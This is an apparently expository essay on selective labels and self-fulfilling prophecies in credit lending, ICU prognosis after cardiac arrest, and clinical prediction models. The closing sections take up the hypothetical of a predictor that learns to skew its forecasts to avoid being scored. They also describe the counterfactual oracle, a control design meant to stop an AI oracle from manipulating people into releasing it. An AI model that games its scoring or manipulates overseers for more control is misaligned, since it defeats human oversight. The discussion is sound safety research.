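A lender can keep the cost down by holding the lottery only among applicants it would otherwise refuse, since it already observes whether the others repay. In the earlier example, 700 of 1,000 applicants got loans and 630 repaid. If the lender also lends to 30 of the 300 refused applicants, chosen at random, and 12 of them repay, it can estimate that 40 percent of the refused group would have repaid. The estimate for all applicants is then 75 percent, with a standard error of about 3 points. Without the lottery, the lender could only place that figure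 between 63 and 93 percent. If the lender gains 1 on each repaid loan and loses 1.5 on each default, it loses 15 on the 30 loans, or about 3 percent of the 525 it earns on the other 700. Thirty loans are enough to estimate an average, but the lender would need many more to find out which kinds of applicant it is wrongly refusing.

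## Retraining on approved cases only

Lenders use repayment records to update their models as well as to test them. A lender might refit its model every month on the newest loans. If the model overestimates how likely a group is to repay, the lender approves loans to that group, sees the defaults and lowers its repayment forecasts. But when the lender refuses a group because the model is too pessimistic, next month's data contain no repayment records from that group that could correct the mistake.

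### Five loans to an unfamiliar group

Suppose a lender starts lending to people it has no records on, such as the newly self-employed. They repay 70 percent of the time, and the lender needs 60 percent to break even. It makes five loans, and stops lending to the group for good if at most two borrowers repay. The chance of this is

0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ + 10 × 0.7² × 0.3³ = 0.163,

so a lender that tries many such groups will wrongly drop about 16 percent of them. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 1.5, each later applicant from a dropped group would have earned the lender 0.25 on average. No later data reveal this loss.

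A group that repays only 50 percent of the time has an even chance of passing the same test, so the lender makes this mistake more often. But the lender then keeps lending to the group, so it will probably discover the mistake after losing about 25. The chance that 60 or more of the next 100 borrowers repay is only about 3 percent.

More frequent reviews make wrong refusals more common. If the lender checks after every loan from the fifth onwards, and stops lending to a group for good once its overall repayment rate is below 60 percent, it will eventually drop about 51 percent of the groups that repay 70 percent of the time. While a group's record is short, one bad spell can push its rate below 60 percent. The lender will also drop every group that repays 50 percent of the time, so its remaining loans will perform well even though it has dropped about half of the good groups.

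### Why more data from the same threshold don't help

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) simulates a new bank that needs 70 percent of its borrowers to repay. The bank knows each applicant's credit score but not how the scores relate to repayment. It first lends only to people who score above a cautious cutoff, then fits a model to their repayments and approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 0.7.

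The researchers sampled 10,000 scores for each starting cutoff, so that a shortage of data couldn't explain the results. When the bank started with a cutoff of 650 or more, on a scale from 300 to 820, the model's decisions were essentially useless, because it was trained only on safe borrowers and had to extrapolate how quickly repayment falls off among the rest. Some lower cutoffs led to nearly optimal decisions.

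Repeated retraining may not help either. Some learning algorithms change a model's decisions only when it makes errors on its training data. If every approved applicant repays, the model makes no errors on this data, however many good applicants the lender refuses. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a lender that starts out too strict and retrains in this way never reaches the best policy, even when that policy is a fixed threshold. The proof assumes that updates never approve anyone the previous model would have refused. Many real models sometimes change their forecasts for refused applicants, but these changes are guesses based on other people's repayments.

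### A retrained model that refuses 90 percent of good borrowers

To show how far retraining can go wrong, Valdrighi and colleagues use an example with two types of applicant, both of which always repay. The common type makes up 90 percent of applicants and the rare type 10 percent. The lender's model has one adjustable number, θ, which ranges from 0 to some maximum. The model forecasts a repayment probability of 1/(1 + e^−θ) for the rare type and 1 minus that for the common type, so raising one forecast lowers the other. The lender approves anyone with a forecast of at least 0.5 and trains the model with the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. With a maximum of 3, the two extremes are as follows.

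| θ | Forecast for the common type | Forecast for the rare type | Who gets a loan | Log loss on the rare type | Log loss on all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | everyone | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | the rare type only | 0.05 | 2.75 |

A lender that saw every outcome would choose θ = 0, the best this limited model can do. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, the forecast for the common type is below 0.5, so the lender refuses them all and never learns that they would always repay. It then sees only the rare type, who all repay, and retraining moves θ to its maximum in one step.

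The example is artificial, since few lenders would use a model that can't give both types a high forecast. A more flexible model might avoid this failure, but the loans to the rare type wouldn't help rule out a low forecast for the common type.

### Assuming the worst about refused applicants

Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping refused applicants in the training data and assuming the repayment chances that would give the model the highest loss. The lender must state a range for each refused applicant's chance of repaying. If the range is 0.2 to 0.6 and the model's forecast is 0.3, the expected log loss is 0.53 at the lower end and 0.87 at the upper end, so the lender counts 0.87. For approved applicants, the lender uses the real outcomes.

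The exact worst case switches abruptly from one end of the range to the other, so Valdrighi and colleagues replace it with a smooth formula that is always somewhat larger. For a refused applicant considered alone, the exact worst case is smallest at a forecast of 0.5, but the smooth formula is smallest at about 0.41, close to the middle of the range. In practice, the method is therefore closer to filling in a moderate guess than to guarding against the worst case.

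In the two-type example, the smooth formula helps even if the lender knows nothing about the common type and uses a range of 0 to 1. Retraining then gives a θ of about 0.11 instead of 3, so the model is close to the right one. But the forecast for the common type is 0.47, which is still below the threshold, so the lender keeps wrongly refusing 90 percent of applicants. If the lender knew from another source that at least 12 percent of the common type repay, the same formula would give θ = 0 and everyone would get a loan.

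Valdrighi and colleagues also allow the population to respond to the model, for instance when loans change people's credit scores. Their target is a stable model, meaning one that is the best fit to the population it produces. For a standard logistic model, they prove that one round of retraining with the worst-case loss ends up no further from the model that full information would give than

(R/γ) × E[(1 − O)(u − l)].

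Here O is 1 for an approved applicant and 0 for a refused one, and u and l are the upper and lower ends of the range. R limits the size of the numbers describing an applicant, and γ measures the curvature of the loss. If the lender refuses 30 percent of applicants and knows nothing about them, the expectation is 0.3. If its ranges for those applicants average 0.1 in width, the expectation falls to 0.03 and the limit becomes ten times tighter.

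Errors can build up over many rounds, but they stay bounded if retraining with full information would steadily approach the stable model. For example, if each full-information round would at least halve the distance to the stable model, the worst-case method's distance from that model eventually stays within twice its largest one-round error. Valdrighi and colleagues don't prove that the method settles on a single model.

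The lender can work out the ranges for refused applicants' chances of repaying from approved applicants who resemble them. Suppose the lender knows that the chance of repaying can't change by more than 15 percentage points per unit of difference between two applicants. If borrowers with a certain profile repay 60 percent of the time, an applicant two units away must have a chance between 30 and 90 percent. Approving more kinds of people can narrow the ranges but never widen them.

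### The simulated lending test

Valdrighi and colleagues tested their method on artificial populations based on credit-score data. In each of 400 rounds, the lender received 100,000 applicants, approved those with a forecast of at least 0.5, and retrained its model with an added penalty for treating Black and white applicants differently. Credit scores then rose for applicants who were more likely than not to repay and fell for the others, with larger changes for people with higher forecasts. The researchers repeated the simulation with ten random seeds.

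The worst-case method's loss was close to that of a lender that saw every outcome, and its final model's coefficients were 0.212 away from those of the stable model. Retraining on accepted applicants alone left them more than 0.363 away. Adding accepted applicants from earlier rounds made almost no difference, presumably because those rounds had left out the same sort of people.

However, a model's distance from the stable model is a poor guide to how well it predicts. Valdrighi and colleagues tested their method with limits on how fast repayment can change that were half and one and a half times the correct value. The final distance ranged from 0.159 to 0.282, but the loss stayed at 0.336. The smallest distance came from the limit that was too low, so the ranges could have excluded some applicants' true chances of repaying and the mathematical guarantee no longer applied. In variants where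 the population responded more strongly, a rival method matched the loss of the fully informed lender despite ending further from the stable model.

The lender also needs a way to set the limit. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that a lender with a fixed threshold can't learn it from accepted applicants, because two populations can behave identically above the threshold and differently below it. They suggest using expert judgement or a small sample of random approvals. In the simulation, the correct limit was 0.15, and their deliberately cautious estimate was 0.457 with 200 random approvals, 0.287 with 2,000 and 0.207 with 10,000. Using 0.287 increased the loss by only 0.001, but the method then depends on random approvals, which a lender might have hoped to avoid.

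The paper also notes that its proofs assume unlimited data and a fixed approval threshold, and that a stable model may be far from the best available one.

### Approving some applicants in order to learn

Kilbertus and colleagues propose that a lender give every kind of applicant some chance of approval, which they call an "exploring" policy. The lender uses inverse-probability weighting, so an outcome counts for more if approval was unlikely. They prove that the lender can then get as close as it likes to the best policy using only the outcomes it observes. Instead of a lottery, the lender could approve every hundredth applicant it would otherwise refuse.

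One of their policies, which they call semi-logistic, approves everyone whose model score is 0 or higher and holds a lottery for the rest:

| Model score | Chance of approval | Weight on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or higher | 100% | 1 |
| −1 | 27% | 3.7 |
| −2 | 12% | 8.4 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 149 |

This avoids turning away people the lender expects to repay, but the large weights make the estimates unstable. One default by a borrower with a score of −5 counts as much as 149 defaults above the threshold. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore update the policy in stages, so that each new version learns from data that a similar version collected.

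They tested these policies on records of offenders in Broward County, Florida, which show whether the police rearrested each person within two years. The simulated decision was whether to release someone. A fixed threshold did slightly better at first, but the exploring policies soon overtook it. After about 100 of the 200 updates, they were also ahead on the average reward since the start, which counts the early mistakes. The researchers note that the records probably have selective labels themselves, and they don't recommend releasing defendants at random.

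*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) includes the cost of learning in the lender's objective. The lender faces a single group with an unknown repayment rate and values future profits slightly less than present ones. Wei proves that the best policy does not require approving applicants at random. The lender should approve everyone in the group while its estimate of the repayment rate is above a threshold, which starts below the break-even rate and rises towards it as outcomes accumulate. The threshold starts lower because, with little data, a low estimate may be due to bad luck, and another loan provides useful information.

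In the five-loan example, suppose the lender initially thinks the group is equally likely to repay 70 percent or 40 percent of the time. After two repayments in five loans, it should put the chance of the 70 percent rate at 28 percent, and it expects to lose 0.29 on the next loan. It could still make 20 more loans and continue only if at least 13 of those borrowers repay. It would lose an average of 5.8 on the 20 loans, but then earn an average of 0.046 per later applicant. If the lender expects more than about 130 later applicants and doesn't mind waiting for the profit, it should make the 20 loans rather than stop after five, as the original rule required.

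Under Wei's policy, a lender can still drop a good group permanently, because once it stops lending to the group, it gets no new data to change its estimate. This policy is best for a lender that discounts the future, since at some point further test loans cost more than it expects them to earn. If the lender cares only about its average profit over an endless future, the cost of any finite number of test loans becomes negligible. Wei proves that the best policies then always keep some chance of approval, whatever the record so far.

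*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends the method to applicants who differ from one another. If there are only a few kinds of applicant, the lender runs a separate policy for each. Otherwise, it uses a model to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying, and refits the model on resampled data to measure the estimate's uncertainty. In tests with credit and criminal-justice data, the policies for a few kinds of applicant needed no tuning and consistently outperformed the alternatives. In the general case, the method was less sensitive to tuning than other methods were.

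In a conference talk about this work, Wei (2021) objected that Kilbertus and colleagues don't account for the cost of exploration. Their algorithm's objective does leave out that cost, although they measure it in their experiments. Wei's method makes the trade-off explicit, but the lender has to specify how much it values the future, and a lender that considers only this quarter's profit will explore very little.

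### People who see only the results of their own choices

Psychologists call a similar pattern in people the hot-stove effect. Someone who has a bad experience with an option avoids it and so never learns that it was better than it seemed, or that it has improved.

*Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* reports an experiment in which an option became either better or worse over time. Some participants saw only the result of the option they chose, while others also saw what the alternative would have given them. The table shows how often participants chose the better option in the second period.

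| Feedback | Option became better | Option became worse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen option only | 44% | 67% | 23 points |
| Both options | 52% | 64% | 12 points |

Participants were slower to notice an improvement than a decline, as the hot-stove effect predicts. Showing them the results of both options roughly halved this difference, but a clear difference remained, so missing feedback can't be the only cause. A loan officer who has formed a low opinion of a group might therefore remain too cautious even with good data on the applicants the bank refused. The experiment only suggests this, because its participants chose between options and always saw at least one result, whereas a bank sees no result from a loan it refuses.

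### Drifting into refusals and seeking them

Ordinary retraining doesn't reward a model for avoiding scoring, though it may look that way when retraining leads the model to refuse good applicants. The previous model's forecasts determined which loans the lender made, and the new model is fitted to all of them. Suppose one of those borrowers had a 0.7 chance of repaying. If the new model lowers its forecast from 0.7 to 0.5, the borrower stays in the training data and the expected Brier loss rises from 0.21 to 0.25. The new model may still give low forecasts to people the lender refused, but keeping their outcomes unobserved doesn't lower its training loss. In the two-type example, the applicants who disappear from the data aren't even difficult to predict.

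The incentive changes if training rewards a system for the total or average score that results from its own decisions. Suppose the lender counts a refusal as zero loss, and an applicant has a 0.7 chance of repaying. A forecast of 0.55, which leads to a refusal, then scores better than an honest forecast of 0.7. An algorithm that tries slightly different forecasts and reinforces those that score well will move the system towards 0.55. The system doesn't need to understand the approval threshold, as long as it sometimes tries a forecast below it.

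Training a system on the results of its own decisions does not reward it for refusing applicants to avoid being scored, provided the reward is profit. Kilbertus et al. and Wei both train on profit and count a refusal as zero. Refusing an applicant with a 0.7 chance of repaying then gives up an expected profit instead of avoiding an expected penalty.

None of the experiments on selective labels, performative prediction or decision markets described so far shows a trained predictor lowering its forecasts to escape scoring, though such an experiment may exist elsewhere. Hudson's neural networks came closest, but they could influence only which forecast the decision-maker scored. One test in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* rewards a related kind of manipulation. If a predictor gives the first of two targets a forecast above 0.5, the second target becomes less variable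 and so easier to predict, but both forecasts are still scored.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether a predictor learns to avoid being scored. They could create artificial applicants with known chances of repaying and train two copies of a predictor on the scores from their own decisions, with an approval threshold of 0.6. A refusal would count as zero loss for one copy and as a Brier loss of 0.24 for the other, which removes the incentive to avoid a score. If only the first copy learned to give forecasts below 0.6 to applicants with a 0.7 chance of repaying, the difference would be due to the reward for avoiding a score, because refusals would remove outcomes from both copies' training data in the same way.

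## Withheld treatment and tests never ordered

Unlike a lender that refuses a loan, a hospital that withdraws life support has an outcome to record, usually the patient's death. But the prognosis that led to the withdrawal was about what would happen if treatment continued, which nobody observes. The death looks like confirmation, even though the patient would have died after the withdrawal whether the prognosis was right or wrong.

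In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2022) imagine Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, so his physician and family agree to withdraw treatment. They think this decision can be highly reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake.

### One hundred poor prognoses

Suppose doctors predict that none of 100 comatose patients will recover. They withdraw treatment from 80, who all die, and keep treating the other 20, of whom 4 recover.

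| | The 80 patients | The other 20 patients | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | treatment withdrawn, 80 die | treatment continued, 4 recover | 96% |
| If doctors had treated everyone and the recovery rate had been the same | 16 recover | 4 recover | 80% |

Counting the 80 deaths as correct forecasts gives an accuracy of 96 percent. Real records look similar. In one study of intensive-care records, doctors withdrew life support from 69 patients because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 68 of them died in hospital (*Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication*).

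Counting the deaths this way also favours the more pessimistic of two forecasters. Suppose one gives every patient a 5 percent chance of recovery and another gives every patient 20 percent. The Brier loss is 0.039 for the first and 0.064 for the second on the recorded outcomes. If doctors had treated everyone and 20 patients had recovered, the losses would have been 0.183 and 0.160, and the second forecaster would have scored better. A lender makes the same error when it records refused applicants as defaulters.

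The 80 percent figure is correct only if both groups would have recovered at the same rate. Doctors are more likely to continue treatment when a patient looks better. If that happened here, fewer than 16 of the 80 would have recovered, and the true accuracy is higher. It could also be lower, because some families insist on treatment for religious reasons whatever the prognosis, and doctors may give less intensive treatment to patients they expect to die, which would have reduced even the 20 patients' chance of recovery. Without any assumption about the 80, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 16 to 96 percent.

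### What experts thought of the patients who died

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to narrow such a range by asking experts about each death. They used a single centre's registry of 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after resuscitation between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 either met the criteria for brain death or were still unresponsive at discharge. The remaining 1,431 died without anyone knowing whether they could have recovered. The share of good outcomes therefore ranges from 26 percent, if none of them could have recovered, to 86 percent, if all of them could have.

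Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 867 of the 1,431 because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Elmer and colleagues included this second group because doctors might have held back aggressive treatments, such as dialysis, from patients they expected to die.

Thirty-eight international experts reviewed the cases by video in groups of three or four. They saw each patient's brain scans and recordings of brain activity, and could ask for more information from the patient's records. Each expert then independently estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if life support had continued.

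| Chance of recovery | No expert thought it was this high | Experts disagreed | All experts thought it was at least this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 518 patients (36%) | 686 (48%) | 227 (16%) |
| 5% | 988 (69%) | 373 (26%) | 70 (5%) |
| 10% | 1,228 (86%) | 185 (13%) | 18 (1%) |

The most prominent finding is that 64 percent of the patients had a 1 percent or greater chance of recovery according to at least one expert. This criterion is lenient because the most optimistic expert in each group decides the result. The median estimate was below 1 percent, so the experts evidently thought that most of these patients would have died anyway. Even so, if the average chance was 2 percent, about 29 of the 1,431 patients would have recovered.

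Nobody can check these estimates against outcomes. The experts knew that the patients had died, and they had gained their expertise in hospitals where withdrawing treatment hides mistaken predictions. As a partial test, Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered and concealed their outcomes. The experts did well, with a median estimate above 50 percent and none below 25 percent. However, they saw these patients' information up to discharge, which may have made the cases easier to judge than those of patients who died in the first few days.

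### Countries where doctors rarely withdraw treatment

A more direct approach is to study patients whose doctors kept treating them. Youn, Park and colleagues (2022), in *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest*, used a Korean registry of 1,373 patients, only 12 of whom had life support withdrawn. They tested a European guideline under which a poor outcome is likely if an unconscious patient has at least two of six signs three days or more after resuscitation:

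- no pupil or corneal reflexes
- no response in the brain's cortex to stimulation of a nerve in the arm
- a highly abnormal recording of the brain's electrical activity (EEG)
- a high blood level of neuron-specific enolase, a marker of nerve damage
- prolonged muscle jerks, which the Korean registry didn't record
- widespread damage on a brain scan

On the fourth day, 660 patients were still unconscious and free of sedatives that could distort the test results. Six months later, 108 of them were living independently. The guideline had predicted a poor outcome for 58 percent of the 552 patients who did badly and for none of the 108. With 108 patients, a true error rate of up to about 3 percent is still plausible.

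Single tests were less reliable. Among the patients who did well, 3 of the 56 tested had a high enzyme level and 9 of the 99 scanned had a bad early CT scan. Requiring two signs removed these errors but left about 340 patients without a clear prognosis, and roughly a third of them did well. A doctor who withdrew treatment from a patient in this group because of one bad test or a general impression could easily make a mistake that nobody would discover.

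Sixty-eight percent of the 660 patients died within six months, even though their doctors had hardly ever withdrawn life support. Many patients elsewhere who die after life support is withdrawn would therefore probably have died anyway.

Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals. All had been in a coma for at least three days, and none had treatment withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. The researchers counted how many of four signs each patient had: missing reflexes, a highly abnormal EEG, no cortical response and a high enzyme level.

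| Unfavourable signs | Good outcomes, judged in the first week | Good outcomes, judged within two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5 of 18 | 1 of 16 |
| Two or more | 1 of 15 | 0 of 16 |

The patient who recovered despite two bad signs in the first week had none by the second, so repeating the tests matters. When Goetze and colleagues used each patient's first EEG instead of the last one within two weeks, the share of recovering patients with a highly abnormal result rose from 0 to 10 percent. The result for two or more signs is encouraging, but it comes from only 16 patients and is compatible with a true recovery rate as high as one in five. Goetze and colleagues note that the Korean registry and ProNeCA, an Italian study in which doctors didn't withdraw treatment, also found no errors for any recommended pair of tests.

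The German study excluded 39 patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment early. Goetze and colleagues compared their test results with those of the patients who stayed in the study. The cortical response was missing in 48 percent of the excluded patients, in 7 percent of the treated patients who did badly, and in none of those who recovered. A model fitted to the treated patients predicted at least a 90 percent chance of a poor outcome for 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data. This suggests that, in these hospitals, the equal recovery rates in the 100-patient table would be too optimistic about the patients who died. But the model extrapolates from the treated patients, whose doctors also saw the test results, which may have influenced later care.

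### Waiting, combining tests and the limits of experiment

Intensive-care doctors answer the charge that their prognoses confirm themselves by pointing to guidelines that tell them to wait at least 72 hours and then combine several tests. According to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*, between 64 and 88 percent of patients who wake up without having received cooling treatment do so in the first 72 hours, so waiting makes many prognoses unnecessary.

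By the same figures, 12 to 36 percent of those who wake do so later. *Distinct Trajectories of Consciousness Recovery During Targeted Temperature Management* found that late awakeners made up 12.9 percent of one group of survivors, and that during the first 48 hours doctors couldn't have distinguished them from patients who never woke. In *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors*, 74.3 percent of the late awakeners had good neurological function six months later. However, *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* followed patients who stayed on life support despite poor test results and found no unexpected late recoveries. The hospital in that study usually observed patients for at least seven days before making a prognosis, so the result supports careful prognosis and not early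 withdrawal.

Doctors don't always wait for a formal prognosis before withdrawing treatment. *Feasibility study of predicting functional outcome after cardiac arrest* (Lagebrant) analysed 1,829 patients from TTM2, a large trial. About half had a formal prognosis under the trial's rules. Doctors withdrew treatment from about the same share of patients in both groups, but the median time of withdrawal was 141 hours with a formal prognosis and 53 hours without one. Patients weren't randomly assigned to get a formal prognosis, and some early withdrawals had other causes, such as organ failure. Even so, many of the patients with early withdrawals died before the guidelines would have allowed a neurological prognosis.

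A lender can approve some applicants it would normally refuse, chosen at random, to see whether they repay, but a hospital can hardly choose at random who stays on life support. It would have to continue treating some patients whose doctors and families had decided to stop. That decision may be right even if the patient has some chance of recovery, because it also depends on what kind of life the patient would have accepted and how burdensome more treatment would be. Randomly withdrawing treatment from patients whose families wanted it would be worse.

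Researchers can instead control when doctors make the prognosis. The protocol for the TEMP-CARE trial, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, forbids withdrawing treatment for a presumed poor outcome until a formal assessment at 72 hours. The assessing physician doesn't know which trial treatment the patient received and makes no recommendation about withdrawal. Doctors may withdraw treatment earlier in a few situations, such as when an advance directive comes to light. These rules leave the final decision with the people responsible for it and give patients more time to show that an early impression was wrong.

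### A harmful model that looks more accurate

When a hospital bases treatment decisions on a prediction model, pessimism that might have affected only one doctor's patients can become policy. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model used to decide who is a candidate for ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10 percent, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. Without ECMO, more of them die, so the prediction looks right. Because the hospital doesn't try ECMO on these patients, it won't find out if the technology improves enough to save them.

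*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. In the 100-patient table, giving the 80 deaths half weight would raise the estimated recovery rate from 4 percent to only 6.7 percent. Ignoring them would raise it to 20 percent, which is correct only if the 20 treated patients are typical of all 100. Reweighting alone can't show whether they are, because that depends on how doctors chose whom to treat.

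van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients while its measured performance improves. In their example, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and keeps radiotherapy for patients with the best predicted survival. Those are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital is now withholding it from the patients it would have helped.

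The table adds invented survival rates for two groups of equal size. The AUC here measures how well the model ranks survivors above patients who died, with ties counting as half.

| | Survival with slow-growing tumours | Survival with fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

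The new policy kills 20 of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours within six months. The model's AUC rises because it had already predicted that these patients would die. If the hospital had judged the model by its AUC, it would have called the policy a success. The hospital never observes how long the patients with fast-growing tumours would have lived with radiotherapy.

A model can also score worse because it helps patients. Suppose a hospital has been treating nobody for heart disease, and its model divides patients into two equal groups, one with a 40 percent chance of a heart attack and the other with a 10 percent chance. The hospital then starts treating the higher-risk group, whose risk falls to 20 percent. The model's AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer, and withdrawing the model for this reason would harm patients.

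van Amsterdam and colleagues also examine calibration, meaning that among patients with a forecast of 40 percent, 40 percent have the outcome. In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would reveal a change, since the model forecasts 40 percent survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20 percent now survive. They prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then it has changed no outcomes. Either no group's treatment changed, or the change made no difference. A useful model should therefore lose its calibration. But a hospital that responds by refitting the model will get a forecast of 20 percent, which is correct for patients without radiotherapy and makes the case for withholding it look even stronger.

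These proofs assume that the model divides patients into two groups, that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues support the proofs with simulations, in which some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1, but they don't show how often hospitals use such models. Under these assumptions, someone who knows the old policy, whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, and whether the AUC rose can work out whether the new policy did harm. The researchers propose this check only for models that hospitals adopted without a proper test.

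In their view, the proper test is a cluster randomized trial, which gives some randomly selected caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. The trial doesn't randomize individual patients' treatment, and the comparison doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. It shows whether the model helps patients on average, but not whether a particular patient who died would have lived.

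### Recording untested patients as healthy

Researchers who train models on hospital records often label untested patients as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens point out in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) that this harms groups more when doctors test them less. They call differences in testing rates between groups "disparate censorship".

Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 people with a disease. Doctors test 80 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second, choosing at random within each. The records contain 80 cases in the first group and 40 in the second. A model trained on these records would estimate half the risk for the second group, and it would appear well calibrated in any test that used the same records. If the hospital used the model to decide whom to test, doctors would test the second group even less, and the next version would underestimate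 that group's risk further.

A hospital could train the model only on patients who had a test, but doctors usually test people who seem ill. Suppose they test 400 of 1,000 patients and find the disease in 60, or 15 percent of those tested. The rate is probably lower among the other 600, but unlikely to be zero.

Outside information can help estimate the disease rate among untested patients. If a survey shows that 10 percent of such patients have the disease, there should be 100 cases in all, with 40 among the 600 untested patients, a rate of 6.7 percent. This estimate depends on the survey being right for this hospital, since a prevalence of 12 percent would raise the rate among the untested to 10 percent.

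*Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, ICLR 2024) presents a statistical model that uses the known overall prevalence of a disease. Prevalence alone doesn't show which untested patients are ill, so the model also assumes that doctors choose whom to test according to risk, except for a limited set of characteristics that may also sway them. Both assumptions improved the estimates on artificial data. In a study of cancer risk, the model's risk estimates predicted diagnoses, and the testing policy it inferred matched known public health policies. The assumption about doctors is the more doubtful one, because the model would treat a prejudice that the researchers didn't allow for as medical judgement.

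Chang and Wiens returned to disparate censorship in 2024 in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*. Their algorithm estimates how likely each untested patient is to have the disease, refits the model using these estimates and the real test results, and repeats the two steps. On artificial data and in a task based on clinical records of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, it reduced the difference in performance between groups without reducing overall accuracy. As with reject inference in lending, the accuracy of the estimates depends on assumptions, in this case about how doctors choose whom to test.

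### Monitoring a model whose alerts change treatment

Hospitals that check a model after introducing it often look only at its average performance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) says clinicians commonly do these checks by hand and only occasionally. Van Amsterdam and colleagues find that guidance from American and European medicines regulators also focuses on predictive performance.

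Frequent checks wouldn't help if the model's alerts determined who got tested. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients, and doctors test all 200 and find 60 cases. They also test 80 of the other patients and find 4 cases. The model flagged 60 of the 64 known cases, or 94 percent. But if 5 percent of the 720 untested patients also have the disease, there are 36 more cases, and the model flagged only 60 of 100. The hospital could estimate how many cases were missed by testing a random sample of the 720. Choosing patients at random for a cheap blood test raises far fewer ethical problems than deciding by lottery who gets life support.

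If the alert leads to treatment instead of a test, the hospital needs to know what would have happened without the alert. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes one option, a hold-out group of patients who receive standard care whatever the model predicts. The review adds that this is difficult for models that predict death or hospital readmission. A hospital that believes its alerts save lives will also be reluctant to ignore them for some patients.

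*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) avoids a hold-out group by comparing patients on either side of the alert threshold. If the alert sounds at a predicted risk of 30 percent, patients at 29 and 31 percent should be nearly alike, except that only the second group triggers it. If 12 percent of patients just below the threshold die and 8 percent of those just above it do, the alert probably saves about four lives per hundred patients near the threshold. The comparison fails if clinicians can adjust the information they enter to push a patient above the threshold. Retraining the model also complicates the comparison, because earlier patients' outcomes then influence how doctors treat later ones. However, a moving threshold also creates more useful comparisons. A simple comparison at the threshold provides no direct evidence about a patient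 with a predicted risk of 5 percent, whom the model may have badly misjudged.

*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test that intervenes on a set number of cases and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether predictions are changing outcomes. A hospital could repeat the test as treatments and patients change. If the answer were yes, the hospital would have reason to doubt its accuracy figures, but it would still need to find out whether patients were doing better or worse.

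The same gap can appear when one AI system checks another. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses automated judges that accept or reject a clinical system's output before it is used. It recommends that clinicians review random and high-risk samples of rejected and accepted outputs, because the judge's criteria may overlook a kind of harm. A fixed set of old cases can reveal that the judge has changed, but fresh cases are needed to check whether it is still reliable for the hospital's current patients.

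## Scoring only the predictions that nobody reads

Payment rules can stop a forecaster from gaining when the lender refuses a loan, but the lender still acts on the same forecast that it later tries to score. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose that people act on some answers and score others, but never do both with the same answer. They call this design the counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions.

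Besides missing outcomes, Armstrong and O'Rourke worry that an oracle could use its answers to manipulate people into giving it more control. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would get it released, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. Their design gives the oracle no reward for any answer that people read.

### The erasure lottery step by step

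1. A user asks a question whose outcome an automated system can measure, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle answers without knowing whether anyone will read the answer.
3. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. The chance of this erasure event is small, for example 1 percent.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and the system shuts it down. Only then do people read the answer.
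5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. The automated system stores it, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.

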